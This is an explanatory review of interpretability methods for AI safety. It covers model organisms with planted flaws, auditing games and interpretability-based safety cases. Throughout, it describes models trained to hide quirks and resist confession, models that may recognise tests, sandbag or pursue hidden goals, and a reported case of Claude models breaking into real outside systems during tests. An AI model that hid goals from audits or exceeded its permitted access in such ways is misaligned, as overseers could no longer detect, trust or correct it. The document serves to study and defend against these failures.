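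McCann recommends integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from $a'$ to $a$. Their correlation with the measured effects in Pythia was 0.98. A correlation this high is largely guaranteed, since an exact average would reproduce the effect, so it doesn't show that anyone has understood the mechanism. For circuit searches, the simplest safeguard is to measure the effects of a sample of components directly.

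### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuit searches can also find different circuits in the same finished model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. Each prompt contained a short sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and the model had to predict the next word. For each model, they used four sets of words of different frequencies and one mixed set, and ran the search three times on each set with fresh examples.

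The table gives the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the connections in circuits from repeated searches on the same set of words.

| Model | Possible connections | Tokens per parameter | Overlap between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 4,300 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,900 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 730 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 300 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 210 | 0.39 |

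Circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped slightly less, by 0.01 to 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this difference reflected separate mechanisms for common and rare words by adding the connections found for only one set of words to a shared core. These connections helped almost as much on the other sets. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the sets were enough to reach at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

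Their tests can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. The copying result still does not rule out very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

Undertraining may explain the low overlap, since the models with the least training for their size have less repeatable circuits. The number of possible connections can't fully explain this pattern, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number, yet the larger model's circuits overlap less. However, the larger model's circuits also contain a smaller share of those connections, which reduces the overlap expected by chance. Repeating the searches at several checkpoints of one model would be a better test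 of whether undertraining is the cause.

Research on toy models suggests that a network can have several valid circuits even after training has finished. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. Longer training therefore may not leave only one explanation.

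If two searches on one finished model overlap by only 0.39, a similar overlap between two checkpoints is not evidence that the circuit changed during training. Tigges and colleagues compared components, which probably overlap more than individual connections do, but it would still help to know how much repeated searches on one checkpoint overlap. Researchers could search each checkpoint several times, keep the connections that appear in most searches, and test whether each checkpoint's circuit works in the other checkpoint.

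Researchers should also test exactly the connections they found. Many studies keep every output of any component in the circuit, which lets information travel along connections the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

The table summarises what each method assumes about convergence and how researchers can check its results on an undertrained model.

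| Method | Assumption about convergence | Evidence | Practical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical influence functions | A single minimum with zero gradient | Poor match to retraining, even after at least 200 epochs | Retrain small models without selected groups of examples |
| Influence functions with the modified objective | None, but the answer is local to the finished weights | Bae and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the modified objective | Avoid claims about how a circuit formed |
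| Unrolling | None | Approaches the influence function as training continues, under stated conditions | Repeat over several runs |
| Local learning coefficient | A minimum | Followed test loss in a grokking network, but so did the weight norm | Vary the tether and reject negative estimates |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | Readable features in random networks, and failure across seeds even in converged toys | Compare with a randomised model and retrain for each checkpoint |
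| Replacing activations with sparse reconstructions | None | Bernas and colleagues found more disturbance at later checkpoints in five of seven models | Measure changes in predictions as well as reconstruction error |
| Attribution patching | None, but near-zero loss can make it fail | McCann found weak or negative correlations in most of the converged toys | Measure a sample of effects directly |
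| Circuit searches | None | Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits with the same function | Repeat the search and test circuits on other data and checkpoints |

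## Do models with a planted flaw stand in for real ones?

Models with a planted flaw only partly stand in for real ones. How easily a tool finds the flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it, and more realistic methods often make it harder to find. Studies so far have varied the last stages of training but not the length of pretraining.

Safety researchers have much the same problem as people who work with toy models. To test an auditing tool, they need a model whose flaw they already know, so they deliberately train a language model to have a particular flaw or quirk, and call it a model organism. They usually do this by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on data that all concern the quirk. But the tools are meant for frontier models, whose flaws would mostly arise during training on a broad mixture of text and tasks.

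Toy models and models with a planted flaw (model organisms) both get their known answer from an unusually simple training process. Unlike a toy model, a model organism keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, and it is often trained only once on the data that plants the flaw. But Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, point out that during narrow training most of the model's behaviour no longer affects the loss, so it can change in strange ways that training doesn't correct.

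### Traces of the training topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports one such side effect. The researchers studied the activations of 33 model organisms on text unrelated to their quirks. The organisms were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 passages of ordinary text.
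2. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right).$$

3. They turned this average into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. They also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of the average to the activations while the model writes.

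One of the models had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent given these results and up to five exchanges with the models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

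Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss, and the training data contain nothing that would penalise the same push on other subjects. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}},$$

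where $P$ keeps only the component along $\bar\delta$. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, so the push had been doing harm there. The third was inconclusive, because replacing other directions did about as much damage.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one part ordinary text to ten parts quirk data made a clear difference, and with equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the broad topic. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the planted facts less well from mixed data, so for that model, at least, the quirk may have become harder to find partly because it was weaker.

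Broad fine-tuning of the kind that makes a chatbot left few or no traces, which is the most important result for real audits. A tool that relies on these traces could do very well on model organisms but have almost nothing to detect in a model whose flaw came from varied data.

### Matching the strength of the quirk

Suppose one training method produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war, and another produces one that does so in 30%. If a tool detects the quirk more often in the first model, that may be only because the quirk is stronger there. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to hold the quirk's strength constant while they varied the training method.

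The researchers used three harmless quirks: a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in two base models of about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven methods. Six of the methods add a separate fine-tuning stage at the end of training, with one of three kinds of data, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

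- **Transcripts** show an assistant with the quirk answering users.
- **Synthetic documents**, such as invented news articles, convey the quirk indirectly.
- **Preference pairs** contain one answer with the quirk and one without. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the first.

The seventh method adds the quirk during ordinary preference training instead of in a separate stage. Szablewski and colleagues could do this because OLMo's developers publish their training data. They repeated OLMo's preference training with the quirk worked into less than 2.5% of the data. This "integrated" version is closer to how a real flaw might arise. They trained 61 models, including repeats with reshuffled or regenerated data.

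They measured the quirk's strength as the share of answers that showed it on 435 prompts about its topic, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the quirk was about equally strong in each version. The table gives the results for OLMo.

| Quirk | Before training | Integrated version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
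| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

The last row leaves out two models trained on synthetic documents. Szablewski and colleagues excluded them from the main results because another language model could often guess the quirk from the models' ordinary answers alone. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts.

This control is much better than none, but it has gaps. For Italian food, the strongest version scores 11.5 points above the untrained model, while the weakest scores 6.2 points above it. In a post about the study, the researchers say they suspect that the methods produce differences in behaviour that a single rate can't capture.

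Matching the behaviour also required very different amounts of training. The integrated Italian-food model was trained on about 378,000 preference pairs, of which some 4,500 carried the quirk. One of the separately fine-tuned versions reached a similar strength with only 256 pairs, half of them about the quirk, at ten times the learning rate. The methods therefore also differ in how long and how abruptly they change the model, and the study doesn't show which difference matters.

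### How much the method matters

Szablewski and colleagues tested four tools for comparing a model organism with the model it came from: steering, the activation oracle, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The logit lens applies a model's output weights to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens they favour. The Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

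Even with the behaviour matched, the tools' success varied widely between training methods. The ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two base models. Most consistently, the integrated version ranked last or second to last for activation oracles and steering with every quirk. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food.

The quirks became even harder to find after distillation, in which a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher's, and aimed for the same quirk strength. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

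| Model | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated version only | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given separate preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original fine-tuning data are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a signature that the tools detect. A student model learns the flaw from answers in the teacher's normal style, so it doesn't acquire that signature. If so, part of what the tools detected in the directly trained models was the style of the training data, not the flaw.

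Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons on OLMo with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to restore the quirk's strength after mixing, while Minder and colleagues kept the amount of quirk data fixed. The unrelated data were also flawed, since about 36% of the main source was duplicates.

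Shuffling the training data changed the results very little, so the differences between methods are probably not due to chance. However, this test covered only the cake quirk, which the tools seldom found.

Sparse autoencoders gave little usable signal. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the level that Szablewski and colleagues attributed to noise, and only barely. On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored above that level, but an auditor would have to suspect the topic already to choose such prompts. The study used a single ready-made autoencoder at one layer, so it is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

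The tools also depended on having the original model for comparison. For the submarine model trained on unmixed transcripts, the logit lens gave relevant words 69% of its probability when applied to the difference between that model and the original, but only about 0.001% when applied to the submarine model alone. An auditor of a frontier model may have no clean version to compare it with. A developer could use an earlier checkpoint, but a flaw acquired in pretraining might already be present in that checkpoint.

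### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders. The result is encouraging, but it covers one model made in one way, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

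In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into separate models using transcripts or synthetic documents, then taught each model not to confess using one of two further methods, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

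With ordinary prompting alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models generated confessions to flaws they didn't have.

How much it helped to use tools that drew on a model's activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made almost no difference on transcript-trained ones. With the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points on both kinds.

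AuditBench therefore extends the main lesson of the lottery to a model about 70 times larger. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the behaviours for strength, so differences in strength could explain some of the variation. They also warn that all their target models are narrowly fine-tuned, which may make them easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely.

A tool can also find the right evidence without improving the audit. In one case, an autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. Success in these games therefore depends on the agent as well as the tool, and a better agent might learn more from the same features.

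### Are realistic models always harder to read?

A follow-up from October 2026 suggests that the relationship between artificial and real models is not simple, so researchers may not be able to treat results on artificial models as an upper limit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good model organism should also keep its original abilities and produce natural-looking output. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes a similar case for more natural organisms.

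Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the lottery's OLMo models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage from fine-tuning can apparently hide a quirk as well as expose it. But with so few models and three quirks, differences between the quirks could explain some of the correlation.

They then planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 versions. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in versions with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in versions with better conversational ability (−0.40). The two correlations involve different abilities, but they don't support a general rule that more realistic models are either harder or easier to read.

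Readable traces also do not always appear. Wang, Bau and Wallace applied a version of Minder and colleagues' test to the medical models and found almost no traces, even in those trained without unrelated data. The training set included cases where the patient detail was absent and the model had to give the original answer, which may have made the models less likely to learn a constant push in one direction.

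Mixing in chat data made these models less natural in one respect. In all six comparisons, another language model could more easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's, because they had picked up habits such as bulleted lists. Wang, Bau and Wallace prefer to average the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

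In one model with the age bias, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels. At $q = 0.6$ and below, the bias was too weak to count as successfully planted.

### The untested part is pretraining

None of these experiments varied how long the underlying model had trained before it acquired the flaw. OLMo 2 1B, the lottery's main base model, was heavily overtrained, and the integrated method changed only the later preference stage. The results are strong evidence that the training regime affects what auditing tools find, but they don't show whether a flaw would be easier or harder to find in a less thoroughly trained model.

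Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier a quirk enters training, the harder it will be to detect, because the model learns it together with everything else. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Their quirks are also benign, and they say models the size of theirs are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception. Wang, Bau and Wallace's models are larger, at 8 billion parameters, but still far smaller than frontier models.

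For a first test, researchers could plant the same quirk in OLMo's public checkpoints from several points in pretraining. They would finish each run with the same learning rate decay, match the strength of the behaviour across runs, and see whether the tools' success changed. A harder version would scatter the quirk through the pretraining text, which is closer to how a model might pick up an unintended flaw.

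### When a planted flaw is still a fair test

Some real flaws may resemble planted ones. Cloud and Slocum note that customers can fine-tune some commercial models on narrow data and deploy them, and that frontier developers' post-training is probably much narrower than pretraining. A model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks might carry a trace of that training, much as the cake models did.

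Model organisms can also be useful without being realistic. *Three types of model organism*, an online discussion, distinguishes organisms that imitate a real case from worst-case ones, which only have to be at least as hard as the real problem. AuditBench takes a step towards the second kind by training its models not to confess. If a tool found flaws in models that were reliably harder to audit than real ones, that would be good evidence that it could find flaws in real ones too. Nobody can yet check that the organisms are harder, because there is no large collection of naturally flawed models to compare them with.

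Researchers still test new tools first on models with planted flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small part of a suspect model on examples of a possible flaw, because a model that already has the flaw should learn it faster. The method doesn't need a copy of the model from before the flaw was planted, which removes one of the lottery's main objections. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, it worked on four of five models but failed on one that had learned to leave tasks unfinished. The auditor also has to guess the flaw in advance.

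*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours transfer to natural ones. It evaluates explanations of models' behaviour "in the wild" and measures how much each tool improves an agent's predictions. Nothing has to be planted, because the predictions can be checked against the model's actual response. But an auditor can run such a test only on situations that someone has thought to try, so a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could go unnoticed.

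## What can a safety case based on interpretability rest on?

Interpretability supports a safety case best when researchers find something in the model that a developer plans to release. Finding nothing offers much less support, because an unsuccessful search is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem if there were one. Anthropic, whose published safety cases are the main examples so far, has used evidence from model internals as one source of reassurance among several.

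### A worked example

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aerospace and nuclear power used them long before AI developers did. Suppose engineers claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries because a sample girder held a certain load in a laboratory. Their safety case must also include a reason to think the laboratory result applies to the bridge, for instance that the builders used the same steel.

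*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI and described four categories of argument, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, and that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. Interpretability matters most for claims about trustworthiness, since a deceptive model could behave well whenever its input looked like a test.

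The table sets out an argument for the claim "this model does not pursue a hidden goal", using evidence from inside the model.

| Step in the argument | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| A hidden goal would show in the activations, in a form the tools can read | Toy models and other language models |
| The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a feature for it | Often an earlier checkpoint |
| Researchers would recognise that feature as a warning sign | Models with planted flaws, usually weaker ones |
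| The goal would be active in the situations tested | The model itself, but only in situations someone thought to try |
| The search found no sign of a hidden goal | The model itself |
| The released model works like the one researchers tested | The model itself, or an earlier checkpoint if training continued |

Only the search gives direct evidence about the model. The other steps explain why finding nothing should be reassuring, and if one of them fails, the search could find nothing in a model that does have a hidden goal. The first step relies most on toy models. Researchers could read the addition network's algorithm because it used a few clean frequencies, but nobody knows whether a language model would represent a goal as simply.

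### The 2024 sketches

Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, described what such a case might look like in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for models that might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on control measures that would limit the harm even from a hostile model, and the third on checking whether training had rewarded deception.

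In the interpretability sketch, researchers would use SAEs or similar tools to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would monitor these features while people used the model. If the features were active more than a handful of times, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. To check the method, one team would build misaligned models and another would try to identify them.

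The argument holds only if these features are active whenever the model attempts sabotage. Researchers could switch off a feature in a deliberately misaligned model and see whether the sabotage stops. If it does, that model needs the feature, but another model might commit sabotage using different features.

Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asked how anyone would find the features in the first place. Under the withdrawal rule, they must almost never be active in ordinary use, yet an SAE generally learns only features that occur in its training data. Goldowsky-Dill listed several ways round this:

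- Train the SAE on the base model, as it was before safety training, and hope that the features transfer.
- Record the model's activations while it reads examples of harmful behaviour that it did not write.
- Instruct the model to behave badly, or alter its activations until it does.
- Learn a feature such as deception from harmless cases, like playing a dishonest car salesman, and hope that it is also active when the model lies about dangerous code.

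All of these assume that a feature found in one setting will work in another. The first also assumes that the feature will survive further training. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, since an SAE trained on an early Pythia checkpoint failed on the final one until McCann rotated the activations.

A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding such features was an open problem, and suggested that a combination of features might work better than any single one. An alarm could, for instance, go off only when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for fictional characters are not.

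In the sketch, Grosse also assumed that a model could not hide its own activations unless training had taught it to, and acknowledged that a real safety case would have to justify this. In an online discussion of the sketches, one reader proposed testing the assumption by asking Claude for a travel guide to San Francisco that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then checking whether larger models do this better.

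Grosse concluded that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

### How Anthropic has used internal evidence

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues made the first full attempt at such an assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. They called the document a risk report because it estimated the existing risk rather than arguing that the risk met a preset target.

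*Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* points out that the pilot report used no interpretability. The report was also a practice exercise, and Anthropic (2025) stated that its safety policy did not yet depend on it.

Many people had expected a developer's safety case to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, has good intentions or is under effective control, with any one of these being enough. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk about the project, describes this approach as inadequate for current models. The project had to abandon it, and the pilot report combined several incomplete arguments instead.

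The next assessment, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, included evidence from the model's internals. It argued that the model had no coherent misaligned goals, meaning dangerous goals that it would pursue consistently across many situations. The table shows where the report used interpretability.

| Internal evidence | What it supported | How much weight it carried |
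|---|---|---|
| Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | Opus 4.6 has no coherent misaligned goals | Anthropic thought it likely, but not certain, to catch goals active in many contexts |
| Steering the model's activations so that it would not recognise tests | Its behaviour in tests was representative | Anthropic ran most of the important tests with and without steering |
| Limited work on earlier models such as Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's models do not conceal dangerous goals for months | Additional reassurance |

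Anthropic did not expect the open-ended investigation to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers had not studied. It also said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to draw a definitive conclusion from them alone. It compared its position to that of neuroscientists, who can't yet rule out deception in a person. The case therefore also relied on the model's training, its limited abilities, its resemblance to earlier models and monitoring of its use.

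METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted document and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

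Their two main reasons were that the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested it could have missed other kinds.

This disagreement affected three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, including one in which a model quietly does poor work on safety research. For these three, Anthropic counted the model's lack of harmful inclinations as a strong reason to expect little risk. METR thought the assessment was not sensitive enough to justify that much confidence. METR would also have been less sure of its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

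METR's review is valuable because it drew on unpublished evidence, but METR did not separately inspect the model's internals, and its own tests of Opus 4.6 measured behaviour. Anthropic could also veto publication, though the only edit it required concerned details of how training had changed since Opus 4.5.

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a more capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stages after pretraining. Researchers used the SAE's features, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", to study why the model behaved as it did. To estimate which features mattered, they used gradients, a shortcut that can be inaccurate.

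Before allowing staff to use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic gave a team that included interpretability researchers 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. The team ran about twelve kinds of assessment and found no coherent misaligned goals. But according to another summary, *Section 4a*, it missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic discovered these only when it monitored the model's behaviour in internal use.

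Behavioural evidence also prompted the biggest change in Anthropic's published view of the risk. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) still rated the risk from misalignment as very low for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its staff then searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

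The fourth incident happened the month before the Opus 4.6 report came out, and nobody discovered it until August. A developer can therefore overlook serious misbehaviour that is plainly visible in its own records, and hidden goals should be harder to find. The incident doesn't by itself show that the report was wrong about hidden goals, since a model can break into a system without having a hidden goal.

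### Which claims need the most transfer

These documents use interpretability to support claims that require very different amounts of transfer. The table lists five kinds of claim, starting with the one that requires the least.

| Claim | What has to carry over |
|---|---|
| This feature is active here, and changing it changes what the model does | Almost nothing, if researchers test the released weights |
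| A monitor will detect this feature when people use the model | The feature's meaning, to new inputs |
| The next version of the model works the same way | The mechanism, through further training |
| The search would have found a hidden goal | The success rate, from planted flaws to real ones |
| The model has no mechanism for deception | Nothing carries over, but researchers need a complete explanation of the model |

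Suppose researchers find a feature for "this is a test" in a finished model, and the model behaves worse when they suppress it. The developer has learned something important about that model, regardless of how long it trained or how messy the rest of it is. Suppressing the feature is necessary because a feature can have a convincing description without affecting the model's behavior.

Using the same feature as a monitor requires more evidence, because people will write prompts in languages, formats and slang that the researchers never tried, and the feature may respond differently to them. Barez and colleagues warn that such failures are silent, because a monitor that has stopped tracking a concept raises no alarms.

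Claims that a mechanism does not exist are the hardest to support. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. Another team might study the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and miss one that sounds harmless but contributes to deception. Many tools also analyse a simpler replacement for the model, such as an SAE's reconstruction. The original may contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks, even if both give the same answers.

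Complete explanations are hard to find even for toy models. *A Toy Model of Universality* explained how networks learn the rules for combining the elements of a group. Barez and colleagues recount that a 2024 study found this explanation incomplete and proposed another, and that a 2025 study found both incomplete. These networks were tiny and their tasks were fully specified, so undertraining can't be the main reason researchers struggle to show that a mechanism is absent.

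### Full understanding, or one layer of defence

Some researchers hope to overcome this problem by understanding models completely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), comparing it to an extremely precise MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. He thought recent breakthroughs had given the field a real chance of success, but that AI was advancing so fast that interpretability might not mature in time to matter.

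A deceptive model can give the answers its developers want, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. If researchers could read those computations reliably, a safety case would no longer depend on whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

Neel Nanda once accepted this argument but came to reject it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) wrote that dismissing behavioural tests as unreliable while trusting interpretability is a double standard. Superposition and the errors in current tools also prevent confident conclusions, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to prove that it contains no deception.

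One reader replied that a developer who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. This would work for the addition network, which performed better when Nanda and colleagues kept only the frequencies they understood. For a language model, it would require far better explanations than researchers have. Another objection in the discussion was that the exact strengths of an SAE's features can carry unnoticed information into its reconstruction, so a developer could think it had removed a mechanism that was still there.

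Nanda expects interpretability to make safeguards more reliable as one layer of several, though not reliable enough for superintelligent systems. Nanda was less sure about this forecast if large numbers of advanced AI systems start doing the research, and did not conclude that researchers should give up on interpretability. Introducing a later interview, Wiblin reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

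The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Nanda acknowledges that Amodei did not explicitly call interpretability the only reliable approach, and Anthropic has used it as one layer of its assessments. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog likewise proposes "many largely-independent lines of defense", including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release.

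How much an extra layer helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of hidden goals and an internal search misses 60%. If the misses are independent, 18% of hidden goals escape both methods. If the internal search misses everything that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 30%.

For some kinds of flaw, behavioural tests and interpretability probably miss the same cases. Most interpretability tools read activations, so they can detect a goal only while it is active. Suppose a goal becomes active in one conversation in 100,000, and researchers examine 10,000 typical conversations. The chance that it is active in at least one of them is only about 10%, whether the researchers read the answers or the activations. Reading activations should add more when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, since the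 activations may show that recognition.

Barez and colleagues also recommend using interpretability as one layer, combined with behavioural and adversarial tests. They worry that a partial analysis can make people too confident that a model is safe, for instance if researchers remove a circuit for deception and don't notice a backup pathway. They therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined.

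### Evidence that expires

A safety case describes one set of weights, but developers keep training their models. After pretraining, they usually train on selected data, then on instruction-following and with reinforcement learning, and customers may fine-tune the result again. In OLMo-2-1B, for example, the short last stage of pretraining greatly reduced the measured importance of one circuit. An interpretability finding made before such a stage may not hold afterwards.

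Training a model to convergence would not solve this, because each new stage changes the data or the objective. Even the converged addition networks went back to memorising when Varma and colleagues continued training them on too few sums.

The same problem arises when evidence about one model is used to support claims about the next. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the earlier model's good record was reassuring. METR, which had seen confidential details of the changes in scale and training, thought the changes might be too large for strong reassurance. METR called this a minor issue because the overall conclusion did not depend on it, but it would be a serious issue for an argument that relied on the earlier model's circuits or features.

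Dangerous behaviours are rare in the training data, and common skills seem to settle first. The mechanisms that matter most for safety may therefore be among the least settled when training stops.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the important tests on the final weights. If a developer has trained an SAE on a snapshot, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, it can check how well the SAE reconstructs the finished model's activations and whether the important features still respond to the same text. It can also repeat the interventions, which are a better test than reconstruction because they show whether a feature still affects behaviour. Repeating the tests after every stage of training would show when a worrying mechanism appeared, and therefore which data or rewards might have caused it.

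Developers should also keep some interpretability tools out of training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove it. If a developer trains a model until a detector stops flagging it, the model may have lost the hidden goal or may just have learned to represent it differently. METR recommends reserving some assessment methods that the developer never optimises against, and a search of the model's internals could be one of them.

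### Measuring the miss rate

A clean result is worth more if the method seldom misses anything. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a model has a hidden goal, and let $m$ be the share of such goals that the method misses. If models without a hidden goal always pass, the probability that a model has one after a clean result is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}.$$

The table starts from a probability of 10%, chosen only for illustration.

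| Share of flaws the method finds | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 3.2% |
| 41% | 6.2% |
| 11% | 9.0% |

Szablewski and colleagues measured the last two detection rates for activation oracles, the first across all their direct training methods and the second only for quirks mixed into ordinary preference training. A developer who measured the miss rate only on easy planted flaws would therefore trust a clean result too much.

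The 70% figure comes from one of Anthropic's own exercises, in which an automated audit found seven of ten quirks that Anthropic had produced by prompting rather than training. The audit missed three, including deliberately poor research, one of the threats the Opus 4.6 report considers. In other exercises, auditors found concerning behaviour in all four models that had learned to cheat in realistic training, and correctly identified three saboteur models in a group that included two harmless ones.

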